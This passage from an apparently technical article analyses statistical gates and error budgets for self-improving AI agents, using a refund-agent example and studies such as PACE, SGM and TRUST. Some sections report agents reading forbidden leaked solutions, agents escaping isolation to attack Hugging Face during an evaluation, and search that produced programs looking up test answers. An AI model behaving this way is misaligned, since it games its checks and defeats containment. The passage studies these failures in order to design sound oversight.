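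In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens in a simulated version of protein design, over 20 rounds of training. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. The cap kept this share near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

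These results support the method where violations are frequent and each action is short. The tolerances of 20% and 60% are 40 and 120 times the refund agent's limit. Neither experiment involved an agent that uses tools over the course of a conversation.

### Which edits the records can cover

Conformal policy control works best when the update only edits a prompt or a memory, the tools stay the same, and the output probabilities are known. To assess the note about trusted customers, the shop would have the model compute the probability of each recorded output with and without the note in the logged prompt, which wouldn't involve any customers. But many companies that offer models online don't give users these probabilities, and the old model may no longer be available.

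| Edit | What the old records can support |
|---|---|
| New memory note or prompt wording, same tools | A capped version, if the tasks are short and the output probabilities are known |
| Removal of a tool | An estimate, if the log contains enough of what the agent does instead |
| New tool | Only the worst-case bound, or a cap that prevents the agent from using the tool |
| New code in an existing tool | Nothing about the new code's effects |
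| Workflow that chooses among several drafts | Usually no exact weights, because many sets of drafts can lead to the same output |

Old records are most misleading when an update changes the code inside an existing tool. Suppose the old refund program checked the total and an edit removes that check. If the agent calls the program exactly as before, every weight is 1, and so is the average, so the data look complete. The estimated violation rate stays at 0.2%, although the same calls can now pay out more than $200 without approval.

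For workflows without exact probabilities, Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratios, but they acknowledge that errors in such estimates invalidate the guarantee.

Old records can still reduce the number of runs needed to test the new version. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that detecting a decline between versions generally requires runs of the new one, but the old version's stored runs can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of live runs. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) combines a new agent's runs on a few tasks with stored runs of earlier systems to estimate its score on a whole benchmark. For the refund agent, this would help most with the service score. It would help less with predicting mistakes with the batch program, since none of the earlier versions could have made one.

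## Testing a candidate before it is adopted

The shop can't tell from old records how often the refund agent's new batch program pays without approval, so under premise 3 it runs the new version on held-out tasks and counts the unapproved payments. This works for an edit of any size and needs no action probabilities. However, the gates that researchers have built for harness edits mostly count solved tasks rather than constraint violations.

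### The gate as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, only when the results would be unlikely if that claim were true. For a gate, the usual null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The test keeps the probability of adopting a candidate that is no better below a chosen level α, often 5%. It can also turn down a candidate that is better, and its power is the probability that it adopts a better candidate.

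A greedy gate has no α. Suppose an edit doesn't affect performance, and the two versions get different results on ten test tasks by chance. The candidate has a 38% probability of winning six or more of them, and if it does, the greedy gate adopts it.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a paired test. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, so neither benefits from an easier set. The test ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, because these show no difference between them. Only one version solves each remaining task, and if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it solves at most half of these on average.

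### An e-process

PACE measures the evidence against the null hypothesis as the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets half of the current wealth on the candidate each time the results differ. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate adopts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. In this example, the candidate loses only the third of eleven such tasks:

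| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The gate adopts the candidate after the eleventh task. Without the loss, eight tasks would have been enough.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays fair games without going into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. This is Ville's inequality. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process, and the gate can check it after every task and stop at any point. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because repeating it after every task and stopping at the first p-value below 5%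 pushes the true error rate well above 5%, and toward 100% with unlimited tasks.

PACE's power depends on the size of its bets. With bets of half the wealth, a typical run loses money unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but PACE will usually reject it however many tasks there are. With smaller bets, PACE would detect the improvement, but only after many tasks.

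ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts for school mathematics. The experiments used 40 test tasks and 120 separate tasks for checking the decisions afterwards. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. PACE adopted only that improvement in all five runs. The greedy gate adopted three or more edits per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate tasks. In another experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models answered with some randomness. The greedy gate adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE adopted less than one edit per run.

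An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did almost as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence, while the e-process mainly saves test runs. The 5% error limit applies to each candidate separately. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) goes further by counting each change against a fixed error budget.

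### Gains on failed tasks and changes on solved ones

A paired test of this kind shows whether the candidate is better overall, but not how much it disturbs what already worked. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, treat the two separately. Let J be the agent's average reward per task, between 0 and 1, and Z the share of tasks that the incumbent fails. L is the candidate's average gain on those failed tasks, multiplied by Z. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks that the incumbent solves. Then

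J_new − J_old ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D,

because in the worst case every change on a solved task is a loss. If the incumbent fails 20% of tasks, the candidate repairs half of these, and D is 5%, then the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06.

The gate only has estimates of L, D and Z, written with hats, and each estimate has an error bound ε. It adopts the candidate if

L̂ ≥ τ, D̂ ≤ δ, and τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

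where the shop chooses the thresholds τ and δ. The left side of the last condition is the guaranteed gain, Δ. The theorem states that the rule adopts a candidate with a true gain below Δ with probability at most β, the total probability that one of the error bounds fails. It assumes that the distribution of tasks stays the same.

The rule stops working for very good agents. No candidate can gain more than 1 − J, since the reward can't exceed 1. But the rule demands a gain large enough to cover the whole permitted change on solved tasks as well as the measurement error. It can therefore approve a candidate only while

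J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where ε combines the errors in estimating rewards, changes on solved tasks and the failure rate.

Suppose the refund agent fails 20% of its tasks by the service score, so J = 0.80, and the shop sets δ to 5%. Cai and colleagues give an example with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 recorded tasks and 20,000 runs of each version on every task tested. With these numbers, ε is about 0.10 and the ceiling is 1 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.86.

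The agent is below the ceiling, but no candidate can pass the rule. With the same numbers, the rule's last condition requires τ to be above 0.216, and a candidate can gain at most 0.20 on the failed tasks. After about 100 million test runs, the gate would reject even an edit that repaired every failure and broke nothing. An agent must be below the ceiling to make progress, but the complete rule can block progress even when the agent is well below it.

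Cai and colleagues also give a rule that can exceed the ceiling. It deducts the losses measured for the candidate instead of the full allowance δ. In the example, a candidate with no measured losses would pass if it gained more than 0.174 on the failed tasks, which means repairing about 87% of them. Most of the remaining threshold is due to measurement error. They also prove that, whatever procedure the gate uses, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − J) for a fixed failure rate.

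Their trial on data-science programming problems shows how strict such gates are. A model produced 288 outputs that could serve as edits, and the gate adopted two. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the outputs appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had generated them. Some probably did so by chance, but further runs of one rejected edit supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks.

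Bounding an average also gives little protection to rare kinds of task. If a group makes up a share w of the solved tasks, the average change within it can be as large as δ/w. With δ = 5%, the bound gives no protection to a group that makes up 4% of the solved tasks, and large refunds could easily be that rare.

### Regression budgets in practice

Two recent systems use simpler rules without statistical guarantees. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, improve an agent by editing a small library of written skills. Their gate tests each edit on up to 36 tasks, half of which the agent failed earlier and half of which it solved. The current library runs on the same tasks again, because results vary between runs. Let F₀ and F be the numbers of previously failed tasks that the current and the edited library now solve, and R₀ and R the numbers of previously solved tasks that they now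 fail. The gate accepts an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

Under the second condition, the regression budget, an edit may not break more solved tasks than the current library does, no matter how many failures it repairs.

On MedAgentBench, where agents look up patient records and enter orders, this raised the accuracy of the model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the regression budget, accuracy reached 81.8%. Without any gate, it reached 63.5% when the model proposed four edits at a time and 40.1% when it proposed one, which was no better than having no skills. Running all the tests but ignoring the scores gave 67% to 71%, so the improvement came from the gate's decisions, not the extra computation.

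The budget is strict, but the test includes only 18 solved tasks, so an edit that breaks 5% of solved tasks has a 40% chance of breaking none of them. Held-out tasks also support conclusions only about similar tasks. When Moll and colleagues added their gate to five other self-improvement methods, each method improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but none improved on new types.

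*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test tasks into two parts. The model that proposes edits can study the failures in one part but never sees the other. The gate accepts an edit if the number of solved tasks rises in at least one part and falls in neither. With three models and three benchmarks, the final harness did better on both parts in all nine combinations. The overall gains ranged from 3.5 points for GLM-5 on software repairs to 40.6 points for the same model on tasks across several apps.

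The gains on the unseen part are weaker evidence than they look, because the gate used that part in every round to decide which edits to keep. It accepted an edit only if neither score fell, which almost guarantees some improvement. For GLM-5 on software repairs, the gain on the unseen part was one more success in 66 attempts.

The system also merges all edits that pass in the same round, and its published procedure does not test the merged result before it becomes the new incumbent. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that edits that pass individually can fail when combined. For the refund agent, one edit could remove the workflow's check of the total and another could remove the payment program's check, leaving none, as can happen when two safe versions are mixed.

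### A higher score with more violations

All these gates certify the task score. A candidate can therefore pass them and violate the constraint more often than the incumbent.

Suppose the refund agent's candidate with the batch program settles claims faster and wins 28 of the 35 test tasks on which the versions differ. In PACE's test, the wealth would reach about 670 if the betting continued to the end, which is strong evidence of a better service score. But the candidate's violation rate is still 2.18%. PACE's result is still correct, because its null hypothesis was about the score. Cai and colleagues' theorem would also hold, since the average reward has risen.

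Counting each violation as a failed task doesn't solve the problem. If the candidate completes ten more tasks in every hundred and commits two more violations, its score still rises by eight points. Zhang, Shen and colleagues observed this pattern in their skill-revision experiments, where scores on harmless tasks improved but unsafe actions on harmful requests increased. The Self-Harness paper concedes that changes with higher stakes need a stronger gate than one that only prevents the pass rate from falling.

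### Testing the constraint itself

The remedy is to change the null hypothesis to "the candidate's violation rate is at or above the limit". The gate then treats every candidate as unsafe until the tests show otherwise. The test compares the candidate with a fixed limit, so it doesn't need the incumbent. None of the gates described above works this way, but the mathematics is standard.

With a limit of 0.5% and α = 5%, the simplest test requires zero violations in 598 tasks, since 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 5%. Tests that tolerate some violations need more tasks but are fairer to good candidates:

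| Test tasks | Violations allowed | A version at 0.5% passes | A version at 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 947 | 1 | 5% | 44% |
| 3,400 | 10 | 5% | 92% |

A candidate as safe as the starting version would thus fail the shortest test 70% of the time. For a candidate with a rate of 0.4%, a test with 90% power would need roughly 39,000 tasks. Adopting versions close to the limit therefore requires very long tests.

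An e-process works here too. Each task without a violation multiplies the wealth by 0.998/0.995, or about 1.003, and each violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.005 = 0.4. For a version exactly at the limit, the average factor is

0.995 × (0.998/0.995) + 0.005 × 0.4 = 1,

and for worse versions it is below 1. Ville's inequality therefore applies, and an unsafe candidate reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. A candidate without violations gets there after 996 tasks, and each violation adds about 300 more. For a version with a rate of 0.2%, the test takes about 2,600 tasks on average. The candidate with the batch program would typically be down to about 0.03 after 200 tasks, and the shop could give up on it then.

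The shop would still want to know whether the service improves, so it can require a candidate to pass both tests. This doesn't increase the risk of adopting an unsafe version, because such a version has at most a 5% chance of passing the violation test, whatever its score.

### A detector that catches the violations

The test counts only detected violations. If a detector misses 30% of them, a version with a true rate of 0.7% shows a rate of 0.49% and looks acceptable. The shop can correct for this by testing against 0.35% instead of 0.5%, which raises the shortest test from 598 to 855 tasks. False alarms are safer, but they can make acceptable versions fail. If they occur in 0.3% of tasks, a version with a true rate of 0.2% appears to be at the 0.5% limit and will almost never pass.

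The correction works only if the detector misses the new version's violations about as often as it missed violations when someone measured its accuracy. An edit can change that rate. A detector that compares each item's price with $200 might have caught the old version's violations but would miss the new ones, because it has the same flaw as the batch program.

A good detector is feasible for the refund agent because the shop defines a violation as money leaving its account without a matching approval. A simple program can total the payments for each task and look for the approval, without a language model. Violations of a constraint such as "never mislead a customer" leave no such record, so the shop would need people or a language model to judge the conversations, and their error rates could easily exceed 0.5%.

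### Tasks that tempt the agent

A version can break the constraint only on tasks that give it the opportunity. If every test task is a claim for a single cheap item, the batch program will pass however many it is given. A random sample of normal work avoids this bias, but most of its tasks will not provide that opportunity.

Suppose that 90% of the shop's tasks involve orders worth less than $200 in total, and that the payment system never refunds more than the customer paid. No violation is possible in these tasks, so the shop need not test them. The overall limit of 0.5% then becomes a limit of 5% on the remaining 10% of tasks. The shortest test shrinks from 598 tasks to 59, and the test that passes good candidates 92% of the time shrinks from 3,400 to about 340. The shop has to know, not just assume, that the untested tasks are harmless, because the test can't detect a violation among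 them.

The tasks on which the agent is likely to break a constraint also depend on the edit. The note about trusted customers matters when a customer with three years of orders makes an expensive claim, and the batch program matters when several items come back together. A fixed set of test tasks, written before either edit existed, may contain few tasks of either kind. The shop can add more, but to estimate the violation rate on normal work from the rate on hand-picked tasks, it has to know how common each kind of task is in normal work.

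The workflow that reuses old approvals is harder to catch because it goes wrong only if an earlier approval for the same customer is already on file. In the Self-Harness experiments, every task starts in a fresh environment, which is good practice for comparing scores. If the refund agent were tested this way, it would start each task with no approvals on file, and the violation would never appear, however many tests were run. The test has to use sequences of tasks, in which a customer gets one payment approved and returns a week later with another claim. Results within a sequence depend on one another, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of sequences than to the number of tasks.

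### Reusing the test tasks

The calculations so far assume that the test tasks had no influence on the candidate. That is true the first time the shop uses them. If the shop reuses them, the earlier results have already helped determine which version is the incumbent and which edits the agent tries.

Part of the resulting bias is luck. If 100 versions each solve half of all tasks, and their results on the same 40 test tasks vary independently, the best of them will solve about 28 of the 40, or 70%. That version will still solve only about half of new tasks.

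The proposer can also learn from the test results. Even if it never sees the tasks, as in Self-Harness, each verdict gives it some information about them, and edits that suit these particular tasks are kept. Shah and Kathrotia describe an extreme case in which automated search produced programs that looked up the answers to every visible test and failed completely on hidden ones. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a rule that happens to cover every tempting case in the test but few outside it.

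PACE doesn't remove this problem. Its theorem requires that a candidate without a real advantage wins at most half of the tasks where the results differ, given everything that has happened in its own test. A candidate adapted to the test tasks can win more than half of them without being better in general. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the effect of reusing tasks across the loop is "an empirical matter, not a theoretical claim".

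The cleanest remedy is to use fresh tasks for every candidate. Twenty candidates at 3,400 tasks each need 68,000 tasks. ZayxShawn objects that an agent rarely has a supply of new tasks with known answers. The objection is weaker for a constraint than for a score, since the shop can check whether a payment had approval without knowing the ideal reply to the customer. The shop can create the tasks by replaying recent requests with simulated customers. Cai and colleagues require new reference data after every adoption, because the old records describe the previous incumbent and were used in selecting its successor. After a rejection, the gate may keep the data only if they still meet the theorem's sampling conditions for the next candidate, which they may not if the proposer has learned from the rejection.

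Another remedy is the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. The analyst works with an open set of tasks and can query a hidden set only through a fixed procedure. The procedure returns the result from the open set unless the two sets' results differ by more than a threshold. In that case it returns the hidden result with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The analyst therefore learns little about any single hidden task and can ask many more questions before the answers become unreliable.

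The noise is a serious drawback when violations are rare. The refund agent's gate has to distinguish 0.2% from 0.5%, so the noise must be well below 0.3 percentage points. Noise that small hides the influence of individual tasks only if the hidden set is large. A shop that can easily generate new tasks is probably better off doing that instead.

### Containing the test

A test runs a version that nobody has certified, and most candidates that reach the gate may be bad. If the 598 tasks involved real customers and money, the candidate with the batch program would make about 13 unapproved payments before the shop rejected it. The test environment therefore has to prevent the candidate's actions from affecting anything outside it. The refund agent needs a copy of the order database, simulated customers and managers, and a payment service that records transfers without making them.

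Agents that can write and run code need stronger barriers. Shah and Kathrotia recommend isolated containers without network access and note that agents have read leaked solutions even when their instructions forbade it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

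Containment makes the test less realistic. For example, a simulated manager who answers within a second never creates the delay that gives the agent a reason to reuse an old approval. If the simulated tasks differ from real ones by a total variation distance of η, the violation rate in use can exceed the tested rate by up to η, even if the agent behaves identically on each task. The refund agent's margin is only 0.3 percentage points, so a simulation that misrepresents one task in 300 could use it all up.

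## Keeping errors bounded over many updates

A test on held-out tasks limits the chance that the agent adopts an unsafe version in any one update. Premise 4 is that errors stay bounded over a whole run of updates, and testing each update well doesn't guarantee this. Each test adds another chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe version. And if each test allows a small loss, the agent can get steadily worse even when every test result is correct.

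### How the chances of error add up

Suppose every test has a chance of at most δ of passing an unsafe candidate. The chance of one or more wrong adoptions in k tests is then at most

δ + δ + … + δ = kδ,

because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound, and it holds however the tests depend on one another.

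"High Confidence Policy Improvement" (2015) incorrectly bounded the chance of a wrong adoption over k iterations at min{1, 2δ}, regardless of k. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to min{1, kδ}. With δ = 5%, the bound for ten iterations is 50% instead of 10%, and from the twentieth iteration on it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the iterations were independent, the chance after ten would be at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But they share data, and Thomas notes that it has yet to be shown whether this smaller bound still holds.

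Only unsafe candidates can cause a wrong adoption. If three of the refund agent's 30 candidates are unsafe, the total chance of a wrong adoption is at most 15%. But the shop doesn't know how many are unsafe, so it has to plan for the worst case.

### An error budget

An error budget fixes this total in advance. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of any wrong adoption and knows that there will be 30 tests, it can run each one at 5%/30, or about 0.17%. If it doesn't know the number, the levels have to keep shrinking. One choice for test k is

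α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K levels add up to δ · (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is below δ for any K. With δ = 5%, the level is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.0054% for the thirtieth.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a budget to self-improving systems. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems, so the statistical version (SGM) requires the change to pass a test instead.

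Let H_k be the event that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and A_k the event that the gate adopts it. The theorem assumes that, whenever H_k holds, the probability of A_k given everything that happened before the test is at most α_k. If the levels add up to at most δ, then

P(H_k and A_k both happen for some k) ≤ δ.

The proof again uses the union bound. The assumption applies to each test given its history, so candidates can depend on earlier results in any way. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the score.

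For the refund agent, H_k instead states that the candidate's violation rate is at least 0.5%. The proof stays the same. If the starting version is within the limit, then with probability at least 95% every adopted version is too. This gives the shop the run-wide guarantee it wants, provided that the test tasks match its normal work.

Most of the conditions concern bookkeeping. The shop must freeze the candidate and fix α_k before it sees any test results. A failed or interrupted test uses up its share of the budget, as a passed one does, and restarting the software must not reset k. The agent must not be able to change the test or the budget record. Preliminary checks on separate tasks use none of the budget, so the shop can discard weak candidates before it starts a test.

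### SGM in simulation

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In each run, a numerical integration program tried to improve one setting, the number of intervals into which it divides a function. A gate that adopted any change that did better on eight test problems wrongly adopted at least one change in 76.5% of the runs. SGM made no wrong adoptions but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. At the end, it solved 77.7% of the problems, compared with 75.8% for that gate.

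A gate that ran every test at 5%, with no error budget, also made no wrong adoptions. It used fewer evaluations than SGM and ended with practically the same score, so the benefit came from proper testing rather than the error budget. When the experiment required more accurate solutions, even the crude gate made no mistakes, and SGM only added overhead.

The budget did reduce wrong adoptions in a second set of simulations, in which candidates could help, harm or have no effect. A gate that allowed a 5% error rate per test, without a budget, made a wrong adoption in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.2% or less for SGM. But nearly all the errors the budget prevented were adoptions of edits with no effect. SGM also missed more real improvements. When the largest available gain was small, it adopted 0.32 improvements per run, while the gate without a budget adopted 1.30.

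SGM was less likely to recognise an improvement of that size in later tests. Its chance was 24% in the first test, 4.6% in the tenth and 1.0% in the fortieth. A better test could have raised the chance at the tenth level, but to no more than 14.6% with at most 512 observations.

Wu and colleagues also ran SGM on a real image classifier, but for only two tests. The gate adopted a candidate that was about 12 points more accurate. It then rejected one that won 401 of the 25,000 comparisons with its predecessor, lost 405 and tied the rest. These tests show that the procedure works in practice, but two are too few to show how often it errs over a long run.

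### What the budget costs the refund agent

At a level of α, the shortest test of the refund agent's constraint needs n tasks without a violation, where 0.995ⁿ ≤ α.

| Test | Chance of passing a version at the limit | Tasks without a violation | A version at 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no budget | 5% | 598 | 30% |
| 1st in the run | 2.5% | 736 | 23% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 956 | 15% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 1,536 | 4.6% |
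| 30th | 0.0054% | 1,962 | 2.0% |

The number of tasks grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of α. The bigger problem is that good candidates rarely pass. If all 30 candidates were as safe as the starting version, testing each at the 5% level with no budget would pass about nine. The shrinking levels would pass one or two. Dividing the budget equally among the 30 tests would require 1,277 tasks without a violation per test and pass about 2.3 candidates.

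Larger samples that allow some violations solve this problem, but they require many more tasks. A single test at the 5% level needs 3,400 tasks to pass good candidates reliably. The thirtieth test in the run needs about 10,700 and can allow up to 27 violations. A version with a 0.2% violation rate then passes about 90% of the time instead of 2%. Thirty tests this powerful need more than 250,000 tasks in total. Leaving out the 90% of tasks where no violation is possible would again cut these numbers about tenfold.

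When the limit on violations is much lower, testing even one update takes many tasks. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, a single test at 5% would require about 300,000 tasks without a violation, 30 times as many as in the shop's log. A candidate with a violation rate of 1 in 250,000, well within the limit, would still fail 70% of the time. The thirtieth test would require about 980,000 such tasks.

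#### When the budget runs out

A fixed budget also limits the total number of updates, unless the tests keep growing. Suppose the shop never tests a candidate on more than 1,000 tasks. The best possible result is no violations. A version exactly at the 0.5% limit achieves this with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.67%, so any test that always accepts a perfect record uses at least that much of the budget. A 5% budget covers seven such tests. After that, the shop can't adopt any new version, even one that never breaks the constraint.

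Wu and colleagues prove a general form of this result. If the levels have a finite sum and there is a fixed cap on how strongly each test's results can favour a candidate, the expected number of adoptions is finite. Their cap for tests with 512 observations is 2⁵¹², so the theorem is no help in predicting when adoptions will stop. For rare violations the cap is much lower, and adoptions can stop after a handful of updates.

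The shop has a few ways to delay this. It can merge ten edits into one candidate and test them together, but one bad edit then causes the other nine to be rejected too. It can make the test larger with each update. Or it can accept a weaker guarantee that covers only a limited period, such as a 5% chance of a wrong adoption in any ten consecutive tests. Older tests then stop counting, so their share of the error budget can be reused. Over 30 tests, however, the total chance can reach 15%.

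### Bounding the share of wrong adoptions

Gao and colleagues relax the guarantee in a different way. Their method, TRUST, controls the false evolution rate, which is the expected value of

(number of wrong adoptions) / (number of adoptions),

counted as zero if the agent adopts nothing. An adoption is wrong if the new version's average score is lower than the incumbent's by ε or more. The theorem states that this rate is at most q over the whole run.

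Each adoption makes later tests easier to pass, because after R adoptions a test at level α takes only α/(R + 1) from the budget q. If the test wrongly adopts an update, the run will end with at least R + 1 adoptions, so this error adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share of adoptions that are wrong. Such an error has probability at most α, so the test's expected contribution to that share is no more than the amount it took from the budget.

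If q = 30% is divided equally among 30 rounds, each test gets 1%. The first test runs at a level of 1%, and after nine adoptions the level is 10%. A language model can give larger shares to candidates that look promising. Its judgment can't invalidate the guarantee, because the model sets the level before the test begins.

#### Two assumptions

The guarantee does not cover losses smaller than ε, which was 10 percentage points of the task score in the experiments. In principle, three updates could each lower the score by nine points, and none would count as wrong. Gao and colleagues also bound the expected size of the largest decline during a run, but this bound includes every tolerated loss, so it can grow with the number of adoptions.

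The theorem's second assumption is a known upper bound on how much better a candidate can do on reused test tasks than on new ones. TRUST draws up to 40 tasks per round from the same pool of 200, so over 30 rounds the gate typically uses each task several times. In the experiments, the correction allowed for about two points on tasks that the gate had used before. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to derive the right value from data. The size of the correction affected the error rate on one benchmark, where 23% of adoptions were wrong with no correction, 10% with the standard one and none with a correction three times as large.

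#### The comparison over 30 rounds

The researchers compared five gates using two models and three benchmarks, which covered questions about several documents, reading comprehension with arithmetic, and programming. They did five runs of 30 rounds for each combination of model and benchmark. They counted an adoption as wrong if it brought no gain on 300 separate tasks, which is stricter than the theorem's definition. The averages over the six combinations were as follows:

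| Gate | Wrong adoptions | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | No adoptions | 0 points |
| SGM with a Hoeffding bound | 0% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points |

One SGM gate adopted no updates in any run, and the other adopted three across all its runs, even though the error budget was generous, allowing a 50% chance of at least one wrong adoption. The main reason is probably that the tests were too small. With 40 tasks, the standard Hoeffding formula requires a measured gain of more than 32 points in the first test and 52 points in the thirtieth. The result shows that this kind of test needs far more than 40 tasks, but it doesn't show that a run-wide guarantee must block all progress.

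TRUST's advantage is also smaller than the first column suggests. The greedy gate made many wrong adoptions but gained almost as much as TRUST on average, and it gained more in two of the six combinations. The starting harnesses contained deliberate weaknesses, so large improvements were available to any gate that accepted them. PACE, which has no guarantee for the run, made fewer wrong adoptions than TRUST but gained 2.4 points less.

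#### Shares of unsafe versions

The refund agent could use TRUST's budget by redefining a wrong adoption as adopting a version with a violation rate of 0.5% or more. The proof requires only a valid test for that definition, so it doesn't need a tolerated loss. With q = 5%, the first of 30 tests would require 1,277 tasks without a violation. After nine adoptions, a test would require 817, whereas the δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule would require more than 1,500.

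The drawback is that if the agent adopts 20 versions, the guarantee allows one of them, on average, to exceed the limit, and that version may handle thousands of refunds before the next update replaces it. Limiting the share of bad versions makes sense for a score, where a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. It suits a constraint less well, because the safe versions don't recover the money that an unsafe one gave away.

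### Slow decline without a single error

Small tolerated losses can also accumulate in medicine, a problem known as bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each drug that passes becomes the reference for the next trial, a series of trials can lead to drugs that are much worse than the first.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same effect in diagnostic software that changes after approval. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most five percentage points worse on each measure and better on at least one.

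In one simulation, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it. Over two updates, though, the software lost 1.25 points on both. The simulation had 200 time steps and 50 repetitions, with these average results:

| Reference for each test | Updates approved | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
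|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Latest approved version | 8.9 | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Initial version | 1.2 | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| All versions approved so far | 1.0 | 78.1% | 77.8% |

An error budget alone would not have prevented this decline, because the tests correctly showed whether each update was acceptable compared with the latest version. For the same reason, updates that each add a tolerated 0.05 points to the refund agent's violation rate can push it past its limit even if the shop measures every rate perfectly.

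Comparing updates only with the initial version prevents the software from falling below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later gains. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The policy that compared with the initial version approved about 42 updates over 100 steps and ended at 74.9% on both measures, up from 69.7% initially. Policies that compared with later versions reached about 80%.

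Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they add an error budget for the tests. They call running out of such a budget "alpha-death" and avoid it with a moving window, which was 15 steps long in the simulations. They concede that their policies can't keep errors under control indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. Among other options, they suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

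### Comparing every candidate with the same limit

For a constraint, the shop can avoid the decline by testing each candidate against the 0.5% limit instead of against the incumbent. The limit is the same at every update, so there are no tolerated losses to add up. If no test leads to a wrong adoption, the hundredth version has a violation rate below 0.5%, just as the first does. The error budget covers the risk that some test does lead to a wrong adoption.

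A fixed limit also keeps one wrong acceptance from loosening later tests. Suppose a version with a violation rate of 0.8% is wrongly adopted. A gate that compares candidates with the current version would then accept others at 0.8%, while a gate with a fixed limit would test the next candidate as strictly as before.

Testing against the fixed limit also takes fewer tasks. If both versions have a true rate of 0.2%, the shop would need about 137,000 tasks for each to have a 90% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the candidate's rate is at most 0.05 percentage points above the incumbent's. The test against the fixed limit needs 3,400 for the candidate and none for the incumbent, because the margin is 0.3 points instead of 0.05 and only the candidate's rate has to be estimated.

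The violation rate can still rise within the limit. An agent that gets better ratings for speed could drift from 0.2% to just under 0.5% and stay there. If the shop objects, it can lower the limit to 0.3%, but a test with similar power then needs roughly 21,000 tasks. Comparing the service score with the incumbent's is still useful because the shop wants to keep earlier gains.

US medical device regulation has a similar rule about references. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new submission for each. FDA slides list preset acceptance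 criteria as part of the validation.

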